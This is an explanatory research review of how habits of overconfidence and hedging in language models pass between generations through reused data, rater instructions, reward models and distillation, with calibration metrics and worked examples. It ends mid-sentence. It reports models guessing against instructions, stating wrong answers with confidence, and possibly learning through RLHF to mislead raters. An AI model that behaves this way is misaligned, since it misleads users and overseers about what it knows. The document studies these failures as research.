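# How habits of confidence and hedging pass from one AI model generation to the next

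## Calibration, hedging and what one model's training takes from the last

Developers release large language models in series, with a new version, or generation, every few months. They rarely start a new generation from nothing. They reuse training data, guidelines for rating answers, the models that score answers and sometimes the trained network itself. They also have older models write text for newer ones to learn from. Facts and skills pass between generations this way. Epistemic habits may also pass on, though whether they do, and by what path, is an open question. An epistemic habit is a stable tendency in how a model handles ignorance, such as how readily it guesses, how often it qualifies a claim or how sure it sounds when it is wrong.

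*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, shows how it sorts replies with a question about the heating value of coal coke, a fuel for blast furnaces. The right answer is 24.8 million British thermal units (Btu) per short ton. A bare "28.0 million Btu per short ton" counts as wrong. A reply that the model is not certain without checking a reliable source counts as an abstention, which covers both declining to answer and professing not to know. A hedged answer, such as "I think it's about 28, but check a reference table," falls between the two. The number is still wrong, but the hedge, meaning wording that weakens a claim, warns the reader. Models that know equally little about coke could give any of these three replies.

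### When confidence matches accuracy

A model has two kinds of confidence: the probability it computes for each token it writes, and its stated confidence, which it can express in words or numbers such as "probably" or "90% sure". The two can differ, and someone reading an ordinary chat sees only the stated confidence.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard condition. Write c for the confidence, and let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration is perfect if

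$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every confidence level p that the model uses. Of the answers it gives at 90%, nine in ten should be right.

Real models miss this condition by some amount, and the usual measure of the miss is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort N answers into M bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between accuracy and average confidence, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

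$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

This error doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, because the formula takes absolute values. If the model had got 65 right in its 60% bin, the error would still be 0.125, even though the model would now be underconfident in that bin. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) therefore also reports an overconfidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. The gap is 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125 in the original example and 0.075 in the altered one. The error also depends on the number and width of the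 bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that these choices can change which of two methods scores better.

A bigger problem is that good calibration need not be useful. The model in the example got 125 of 200 answers right. If it had given every answer 62.5% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but a user couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to trust. The Brier score, the average of (c − Y)², accounts for this, and lower is better. The overconfident model scores 0.25 and the constant 62.5% scores 0.234. A model that gave 70% to the first hundred answers and 55% to the second would score 0.229, because its confidence would be accurate and would also separate the safer answers from the riskier ones.

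### How often a model guesses when it does not know

Calibration error needs a confidence for each answer. The hallucination rate needs only the answers. Jackson and colleagues define it over the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

Here i counts wrong answers, p partly right ones and a abstentions. A model with 40 right answers, 45 wrong and 15 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 45/60 = 75%. Another with 40 right, 15 wrong and 45 abstentions has a rate of 25%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would show no difference between them. In the first round of the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) both reached 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

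Other researchers use the same name for other fractions, so comparing published figures can mislead. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, so the 75% model would score 45%. The same paper also reports wrong answers over attempted answers, which here is 45/85, or 53%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) also divides by all questions. It found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.80% of its test subjects correctly but hallucinated on 30.00% and 58.67% of them, respectively. Dividing instead by the questions each model failed to get right gives about 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma, which almost never abstained.

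The coal coke test's prompt instructs every model to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining over a wrong answer, so a high hallucination rate means guessing against instructions. The grading rules count a reply as an abstention only if it gives no answer, so the incorrect reply "I think it's about 28" is graded as wrong despite the hedge. A model could therefore hedge every error without changing its hallucination rate. Guessing, hedging and overconfidence are separate habits, and a later generation could change in one without changing in the others.

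### The stages of training and what each can reuse

A training recipe is all the instructions, data, scoring models, starting weights (the numbers that make up the network) and procedures used to make a model. A habit could pass to the next model through any part of the recipe that a developer reuses. Most companies keep their recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its own. It released the first OLMo models in February 2024, OLMo 2 in November 2024 and Olmo 3 in November 2025 (*Project Greenhouse*, 2026). With OLMo 2, the institute released the weights, the full training data, the code and thousands of intermediate snapshots (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). It did the same with Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025), so outsiders can see what one generation took from the last.

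Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which does not yet converse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then runs on through Jeb Bush, John McCain, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A developer can reuse the weights from this stage, which saves a lot of time. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took roughly 56 days on its cluster, and about 47 of those went into producing the base model. Ettinger and colleagues nonetheless pretrained a new base. They then built three lines of models on it: Think, which writes out its reasoning, Instruct, which gives short direct answers, and RL-Zero, which is for research on reinforcement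 learning. Anything the base had learned about guessing was available to all three.

Before finishing the base model, the team trained it further on smaller, hand-picked mixtures that draw heavily on the older generation. One includes all of OLMo 2's 10.7-billion-token mathematics set, except for some overlap with test questions. It also samples the instruction data of Tülu 3, an earlier recipe from the same institute. Much of the rest is synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote web pages on mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote chains of reasoning. To teach Olmo 3 to handle long documents, the team had OLMo 2 Instruct write exercises and inserted them into scientific papers. Some exercises ask for word counts, and others recast a passage as a school quiz, a debate or an encyclopedia entry. These papers supply about 16% of the 50-billion-token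 mixture for that step. A quiz or an encyclopedia entry has a tone of certainty as well as content, so a habit could pass to Olmo 3 through this text, although the 16% share is not evidence that one did.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains a base model further on chosen examples, here pairs of a prompt and a good response. When another model writes the responses, this is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs (or, in some versions, its probabilities). For Olmo 3 Think, the main teachers were QwQ-32B, which wrote most of the mathematics and code solutions, and DeepSeek R1, which wrote the chat and safety responses. For Instruct, the team built on the OLMo 2 mixture and replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. They also filtered out responses that mention other developers or carry another model's identity,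 presumably so that Olmo would not introduce itself as someone else's product. A tendency to sound sure is harder to filter out this way, because it is not as easy to search for as a company name.

The next stage is preference training, which uses preference data, pairs of answers with a record of which one a rater preferred. In the classic version, the developer trains a reward model on the pairs to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Olmo is instead trained with direct preference optimization, which uses the pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, which one would expect to include hedging.

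The raters at this stage are often models too. For OLMo 2, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the team collected answers from 20 outside models and from its own half-trained ones. GPT-4o scored them on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the highest average was preferred. Because a high helpfulness score can offset a low honesty score, a confident guess can beat an admission of not knowing, even though half the criteria concern truth. Olmo 3 relies more on a cruder rule that needs no judge, taking the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Instruct adds pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, and both lines reuse some prompts from OLMo 2's preference set.

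Ettinger and colleagues found that models trained on these pairs became wordy, because model judges favored longer answers and large models write longer answers than small ones. The team responded by limiting the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat portions of the data. This isn't direct evidence about calibration, but a judge's preference for confident answers would be passed on in the same way.

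The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Olmo 3, a program gives a mathematics answer 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. An abstention earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. For open-ended chat, Qwen3 32B judges the answers and gives each a score between 0 and 1. A developer can reuse the problems, the judge and the judge's instructions.

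### Where the overconfidence shows up

The finished model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, was overconfident on a set of science questions. *The Illusion of Certainty* reports that its confidence averaged 83.1%, while its accuracy was 33.8%.

Evidence from other models suggests that most overconfidence of this kind appears after pretraining. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their finished versions on about 22,000 factual questions, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models compute. Expected calibration error was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the base models and between 0.26 and 0.40 for the finished ones. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Accuracy also fell, from 55.3% to 45.6%, which might explain 0.10 of the rise; higher confidence must explain the rest. The number of wrong answers at 95% confidence or above rose from 38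 to 596.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changed weights and little of it to the chat format that surrounds a prompt, but their counts from a separate comparison suggest that the format matters too. Llama 3 8B made 637 near-certain errors with the chat format and 108 without it, while its base model made 18. The changed weights raised the count sixfold, and adding the format raised it almost sixfold again, so a comparison of two generations has to hold the format fixed.

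Studies differ on which later stage of training harms calibration. Huang and colleagues found that the harm begins in fine-tuning, which narrows the range of answers a model considers, and grows in preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in several ways on identical data and found that fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The results may differ because the second study fine-tuned on correct labels rather than chat. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) adds that the result depends on when confidence is measured. Its reinforcement-learning model was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but after reasoning, its confidence was the best guide to which answers were reliable.

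*Know When You're Wrong* used no raters to build its preference pairs. The preferred answer was the correct label, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or an empty string. Calibration still got worse, so a training method can produce overconfidence even when the data doesn't reflect anyone's taste for confident answers. Finding the same overconfidence in two generations is therefore not enough to show that one got it from the other.

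### Inheritance and relearning

The recurrence of a habit of confidence or hedging in a new model can be read as inheritance or relearning. It is inheritance if something carrying the habit passed to the new model, and relearning if the same incentives produce the habit in each generation, with nothing passed on.

Removing a reused part of training can help show whether a model inherited a habit through that part or relearned it from its own incentives. Suppose two successive models both have a hallucination rate of 75% and learned from the same preference pairs, and the developer retrains the newer one without those pairs. The rate should fall, perhaps to 50%, if the pairs carried the habit, but it should return to around 75% if the model relearns the habit from its incentives.

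A rate of 75% does not establish relearning, because the habit may also have come in through the fine-tuning text, in which case cutting one of two routes changes little. A drop can mislead too, because deleting the pairs removes a whole stage of training, and that stage may raise confidence regardless of who picked the winners. Replacing the pairs with others from an unrelated source is safer, though such a source is hard to find when the available judges are themselves chat models with similar training.

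Ettinger and colleagues ran a swap of this sort for another purpose. They trained the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on either OLMo 2's preference data or the new mixture of pairs. The first version averaged 55.5 across nine benchmarks, and the second averaged 60.4. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, code and chat quality, but not calibration. Giving both versions a test like the coal coke one would provide evidence about habits of confidence and hedging.

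If each new model relearns guessing from the way it is scored, the guessing should fade when developers score an abstention above a wrong answer, even if they keep every reused part.

Four of the explanations on offer name a route of inheritance, and the last is relearning:

1. Rating instructions and raters' tastes stay much the same from one generation to the next, so each new batch of preference data favors the same confident manner.
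2. Developers reuse reward models, and a scorer that gives high marks to assured answers trains the next model to produce them.
3. Newer models learn from text that older models wrote, and they copy its certainty and its hedges along with its content.
4. Successive models start from the same pretrained weights, which already hold the tendency or make it easy to bring out.
5. Each generation learns the habit afresh, because its tests and rewards give a lucky guess full credit and an honest "I don't know" none.

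## The case that rating instructions and raters' tastes carry the habit

In preference training, raters choose between answers. If they tend to pick "It's Nouakchott" over "I think it's Nouakchott", the next model learns to leave out "I think", whether or not it can reliably name the capital of Mauritania. On this explanation, habits of confidence start with these choices, which depend on the developer's instructions and the raters' own tastes. Both may change little between generations. A developer can keep the same instructions, hire from the same pool of raters and reuse old comparisons alongside new ones, and each of these would push the new model toward its predecessor's habits.

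This explanation works if raters mildly dislike hedges, strongly dislike refusals and overlook mistakes that sound authoritative, even if they don't enjoy overconfident answers. Researchers have found some evidence of all three, mostly in experiments on models from 2023.

### What developers tell raters

By 2023 a single overall score had become the standard way to judge open-ended answers, according to *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The paper cites OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), an early model trained on human ratings, as an example. With a single score, the rater has to decide how much to mark down an answer for an unjustified claim.

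Hosking and colleagues published the instructions they gave their human raters. One group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be to receive each one. Another group checked answers for a list of errors, including refusals of reasonable requests and factual mistakes, which raters were advised to check on Wikipedia or Google. The list had no entry for unwarranted confidence. Its entry on refusals included the sentence "A poor quality attempt to answer a reasonable request is allowed." Raters could still mark a bad guess as a factual error, but only if they noticed the mistake, whereas anyone can spot a refusal. The instructions were written for a study, not a product, although two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere, which develops language models.

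In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), asking raters for honesty may not help much if they disagree about what it means. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists "honest" among the criteria that raters can interpret differently even when they share values. It also warns that raters who are unsure but have to give a rating may record a preference they don't have, and recommends an "unsure" option.

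OpenAI is much more explicit about the behavior it wants. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the spec, the model should express uncertainty whenever that would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. By default it should use phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages, so a user who wants to check the model's calibration has to ask for numbers.

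In the examples, both overconfidence and excessive caution count as violations. If a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", a string of characters that normally takes a program to compute, the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe it's" is a violation, and giving the same hash without the hedge is a worse one. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, replying only that the reasons are speculation is also a violation. The model should pass on what reports suggest and add that neither company has confirmed it.

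A rater who applied OpenAI's ranking would always prefer "I don't know" to a wrong guess. The ranking doesn't settle when a model should hedge, however, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a rater awards 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, from best to worst. A model with probability p of being right can then expect these scores:

$$\text{confident: } 4p-2 \qquad \text{hedged: } 2p-1 \qquad \text{no answer: } 0$$

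Above p = 0.5 the confident answer scores best, and below it abstaining does. Hedging never scores best. If the rater gives a confident wrong answer −4 points, the confident answer's score becomes 6p − 4, and hedging scores best between p = 0.5 and p = 0.75. These points are invented, but anyone who turns the ranking into scores has to choose some, so two developers could follow the same published text and train different habits.

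On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model "is uncertain about" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The update also dropped much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and judges them similar in philosophy and in practice. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character and virtue.

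These documents guide different kinds of raters. The raters for InstructGPT and for Hosking and colleagues' study were people, while the rater for OLMo 2 was GPT-4o. OpenAI says it trains its models to align with the Model Spec, and its *our approach to the model spec* adds that the Spec contains commitments about training intent as well as behavior. Neither statement establishes whether people, grading models or both consult the Spec when they compare answers.

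In its public guidance, OpenAI asks for hedges where the model has real doubts. If its models still overstate their confidence, they probably did not learn to do so from the published wording. The case would have to rest on the company's private instructions, raters' tastes or old ratings.

### What raters reward

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on raters' tastes. In 2023 they asked nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any wording about certainty. When the prompts asked for a level of certainty, step-by-step reasoning or both, about 20% of answers contained a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained a hedge. Of the answers with strengtheners, 47% were wrong.

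To find where this began, Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, they tested a base model, a fine-tuned version and a version also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For LLaMA-2, they compared base models with finished ones. The base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the models trained on human preferences did the reverse. Because the fine-tuned GPT-3 model still favored hedges, the shift seems to have come from preference training. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the models were released products and may have differed in other ways.

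They then tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The question was always "What is the capital of X?" and the reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's". Leaving out the answer let them measure how the model scored the wording, separately from accuracy. In a separate trivia game, 25 people saw the same kinds of openings and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

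| Wording | Example | How often people relied on it | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The answer is" | 86% | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | "I'm certain it's" | 89% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | "I think it's" | 10% | −1.86 |

Hedges scored worst, which fits the case. But the reward model also scored strengtheners far below plain statements, even though people trusted the two about equally. It seems to have rewarded leaving out any comment on certainty, rather than sounding as sure as possible. The effect on readers is much the same, because people take a plain statement as confident.

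The preference data showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets used to train the reward model: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one with "synthetic" in its name, whose preferences may not all be human. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72% and 2.95%. Raters were therefore biased against hedges but not toward strong wording. In direct comparisons, they preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

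This bias is small. With equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, the first pair of figures means that a text with a hedge lost about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Even that may overstate the dislike of hedging, because hedged answers can be worse in other ways. In the multiple-choice tests, only 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of strengthened ones, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject more hedged answers. The replies scored by the reward model contained no answers that could be right or wrong, but the model could still have learned from its training data that hedges tend to accompany mistakes. The bias could matter a great deal if later training enlarges it, but it can't by itself explain why some models almost never hedge.

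Hosking and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of error lower the scores raters give a text. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. One group of raters had marked the errors in 900 texts (summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), while a different group gave the same texts overall scores. The difference is probably partly because refusals are easier to spot. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, raters' agreement was 0.94 about what was a refusal and 0.64 about what was a factual error. The refusals included any failure to help with a reasonable request, so the study doesn't quite measure how raters treat an honest "I don't know". But "I don't know" also leaves a rater without an answer, so raters may well treat it the same way.

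In a further experiment, hidden instructions told models to write either in a cautious, uncertain way or with authority. The raters looked for factual errors, and the authors checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found these rates:

| Manner | Texts with factual errors, according to raters | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
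| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, which contained the most. The authors knew what they were studying when they checked the texts for errors, and they concede that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious texts were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the checks would have to be heavily biased to produce a gap of 22 points.

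Even a well-written instruction could fail if raters miss errors. Suppose raters follow OpenAI's ranking and use the harsher scores above, with −4 for a confident wrong answer. A model that is right 30% of the time would average −2.2 points for a confident answer, −0.4 for a hedged one and 0 for abstaining. But suppose the raters catch only 9% of errors in confident answers and 57% in hedged ones, which are the ratios of the raters' rates to the authors' in the table, and treat the rest as correct. A confident answer would then average about 1.6 points, a hedged one 0.2 and abstaining still 0, so raters who followed their instructions would teach the model to bluff. Real raters may do better on short factual questions, which are easier to look up than the claims in a how-to guide.

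Hosking and colleagues also found that assertiveness and overall quality scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, though they couldn't tell which caused which. Their evidence that preference training makes models more assertive is preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. But the models also differed in size and training data, so the training method may not be the reason.

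One of their examples also complicates the picture of a bolder model. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command gave a recipe, while Llama 2 gave none, warned that making it at home may be illegal in some places and advised against trying. Preference training can evidently make a model quite cautious about safety, which is a different habit from admitting ignorance and may well have come from different instructions.

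### How old ratings can outlast the instructions behind them

Ratings depend on the instructions raters receive. When Hosking and colleagues had raters check for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked nearly all of those errors more closely than did the scores of raters who hadn't seen the list. A developer that added "unjustified confidence" to its list could therefore expect raters to penalize it more in the next batch.

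New rating instructions would not change the comparisons already collected. Preference data usually don't include the instructions that the rater followed, and the training method treats every choice alike. Suppose a developer has 80,000 old comparisons between a hedged answer and a plain one, in which raters chose the plain answer 55% of the time. It rewrites its instructions to favor appropriate hedges and collects 20,000 new comparisons, in which raters choose the hedged answer 60% of the time. In the combined data, the plain answer still wins 52,000 times out of 100,000, so training on them would still favor plain answers.

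Asking new raters to judge the old pairs would help only where the two answers differ in how much they hedge. In the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, about one text in twenty contained a hedge, so most pairs offered no choice between hedging and not hedging. If neither answer in a pair admits ignorance, raters can't reward that admission, whatever their instructions. The data therefore passes on the habits of the models that wrote the answers as well as the raters' preferences.

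Developers can also reuse ratings from earlier projects. OpenAI and Anthropic released preference data that OpenAssistant then used to train its reward model, so that model learned partly from choices made under two other companies' instructions. Whether the same thing happens inside a company depends on how much of its old data it reuses. Olmo 3 reused prompts from OLMo 2's preference data but with new answers, so the old choices would not carry over.

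### Newer raters with different tastes

Many raters are now models, so the tastes being passed on may no longer be human. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a preference dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, had rated answers about images. In pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 15%, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to" occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones. In the older datasets, hedges were instead about 12% more common in the rejected texts.

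The two results aren't directly comparable. "Appears to be" is a natural phrase for describing a photograph and may not signal uncertainty. The preferred descriptions may also have been better in other ways. But the same paper reports that model judges can reward wordier, more hedged answers even when the visual content stays the same. This counts somewhat against the idea that raters' taste for confidence stays constant across generations. It fits better with the broader claim that raters' tastes shape habits, which predicts that a developer who switches from human raters to a judge like GPT-4V will get a model that hedges more.

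*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives another example of a reward model favoring a different answer than people do. On a technical question, most human raters preferred an answer with specific details, while the reward model scored one that listed broad topics higher. A vague answer can sound completely confident, so vagueness isn't the same as hedging. But it lets a model avoid checkable claims without disclosing that it lacks the details, and a developer counting phrases such as "I think" wouldn't notice.

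Comparisons across languages show that models also use overconfident wording in languages other than English, but they don't isolate raters as the cause. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave each model equal numbers of examples of certain and uncertain wording. Averaged over the languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one.

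GPT-4o's hedging varied with the language. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak ones such as "I think", whereas in Mandarin 80% were strong. This matches how linguists describe ordinary usage in those languages. If the tastes of English-speaking raters alone had determined how much the model hedged, it would probably have varied less. Raters who speak each language or the pretraining text could have produced the differences. Rathi and colleagues mention both raters' preferences and pretraining text as possible sources of overconfidence, and their experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

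### A disputed study of misled raters

People who argue that raters teach models to mislead often cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. In one of its experiments, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. After reinforcement learning, the model's arguments scored higher, but its answers were no more accurate. The paper describes this as an unintended result of ordinary training.

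Researchers who had planned to build on the study found serious problems in its code. It cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the model could read 4,096, so the passage needed to answer most questions was missing. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but none of the story. Neither model could determine which answer was right, so there was little to reward besides persuasive writing. When the researchers re-ran the original setup, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

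The critics then used a model that could read longer texts, gave both models the full story and had the trained model reason before answering. Scores and accuracy now rose together. When they went back to the shortened stories with the new model, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. The critics re-ran only one of the study's setups and didn't repeat its tests with human judges.

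The original researchers replied that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to read a long source. That is reasonable to study, but it makes the experiment a model of raters who can't check the answer rather than of preference training in general. The critics accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this study shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

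The dispute weakens the evidence that ordinary preference training makes models more misleading. It doesn't affect the findings on raters who overlook confident errors or reject hedges, which came from different experiments. The disputed study also didn't measure hedging or compare one model generation with the next.

The most serious gap in this explanation is that neither Zhou and colleagues nor Hosking and colleagues tested whether keeping the same instructions or ratings made a habit recur in a later model. The first study compared stages of training, and the second compared styles of answer. Most developers keep their rating instructions private, so outsiders usually can't tell whether two generations shared them. The pairs made without raters in *Know When You're Wrong* also harmed calibration, so overconfidence could return even if a developer replaced every instruction and rater.

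## The case that reused reward models carry the habit

A developer who hires new raters but keeps a reward model that learned from the old ones still trains on the old raters' preferences, including a dislike of "I think" that perhaps nobody intended or noticed.

Researchers have shown fairly clearly that many reward models favor confident wording. The evidence that training passes this preference on to language models is mixed, and there is very little evidence on whether developers reuse a reward model from one generation to the next.

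### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning the results of contests into ratings. In the version that Lambert derives, each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer i to answer j depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(\text{rater picks } i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}, \quad \text{written } \sigma(r_i - r_j) \text{ for short}$$

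Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred. To build the scorer, a developer usually takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the weights to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by lowering −log σ(r_c − r_r) for each pair of answers, where r_c is the chosen answer's score and r_r is the rejected answer's score.

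The language model then trains for high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from where it started. A coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty. If training reached its optimum, the probability of giving answer y to prompt x would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_ref is the starting model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights answers that the model might already have given. Because the formula divides scores by β, a small β turns small differences in score into large differences in behavior.

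### How a slight preference can remove most hedges

Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in a hedge, and choose the unhedged one 55% of the time. The score gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. With β = 0.1, training divides the odds of hedging by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that hedged 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) would then hedge about 3% of the time (odds of 0.034).

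These raters had only a slight preference, but the model has almost stopped hedging. The weaker bias in the older preference datasets, where hedged texts lost about 53% of the time, would still reduce the same model's hedging to 7%. If the developer then trains a new model that also starts out hedging 20% of the time, the stored scores will reduce its hedging to 3% too, even though no rater has seen any of its answers.

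The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1 hedging would fall only to 17%, and at 0.05 it would fall below half a percent. The example also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the scorer learns the raters' preference exactly. Real runs stop after a set number of steps, and the scorer that Zhou and colleagues tested may have exaggerated that preference. It scored plain openings 5.89 points higher than hedged ones, which by this formula implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

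A less obvious assumption is that the model hedges at the same rate on every question. Suppose it instead hedges 90% of the time on the hardest fifth of questions and 2.5% of the time on the rest, still 20% overall. After the same training, it would hedge 55% of the time on the hard questions and 11% of the time overall. So a model that hedges mainly when it doesn't know the answer would keep more of its hedges than one that hedges at the same rate on every question.

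### How reward models score confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor high stated confidence. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each answer, drawing high numbers at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. They also put an instruction before the question to rate confidence from 0 to 10, so that the reward model could interpret the number.

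ArmoRM, a public reward model built on Llama 3, picked the better answer in 92% of the original pairs. With confidence numbers attached, it chose as follows:

| Comparison | Outcome | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same good answer, high or low confidence | Chose high | 97% | 61% |
| Same poor answer, high or low confidence | Chose high | 87% | 53% |
| Poor answer with high confidence, good answer with low | Chose the poor answer | 59% | 11% |

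A preference for confident good answers is reasonable, so the problem is in the other two rows. With the instruction, a random number made the scorer choose the worse answer more often than the better one. Without the instruction, the preference for confident poor answers almost disappeared. Ordinary chats don't usually include a request for a rating, so the larger figures probably overstate the effect there.

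Results for other scorers varied. Tülu 2 DPO, a language model that can also serve as a scorer, chose the high number on 59% of poor answers even with the instruction. StableLM 2 12B preferred high numbers with the instruction and low ones without it.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested hedges expressed in words, which are closer to ordinary conversation. It compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Apart from abstentions, its ideal scorer would rank answers as OpenAI's Model Spec does, so a hedge would lower the rank of a right answer and raise that of a wrong one.

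All five reward models in the study broke that order by preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Four of the five were at or near the top of a leading benchmark for reward models, so the bias isn't confined to old or weak models.

### Whether the bias reaches the trained model

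A biased scorer matters only if it changes the model trained with it. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained one version on ordinary prompts and another with the same scorer but with a quarter of the single-turn prompts asking for a confidence rating, so that the scorer's bias could affect training. They also devised two remedies.

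PPO-M repairs the scorer before training begins. It makes four copies of each pair's answers, giving the chosen answer c and the rejected answer r both a high confidence number h and a low one l, and fine-tunes the existing reward model R to minimize

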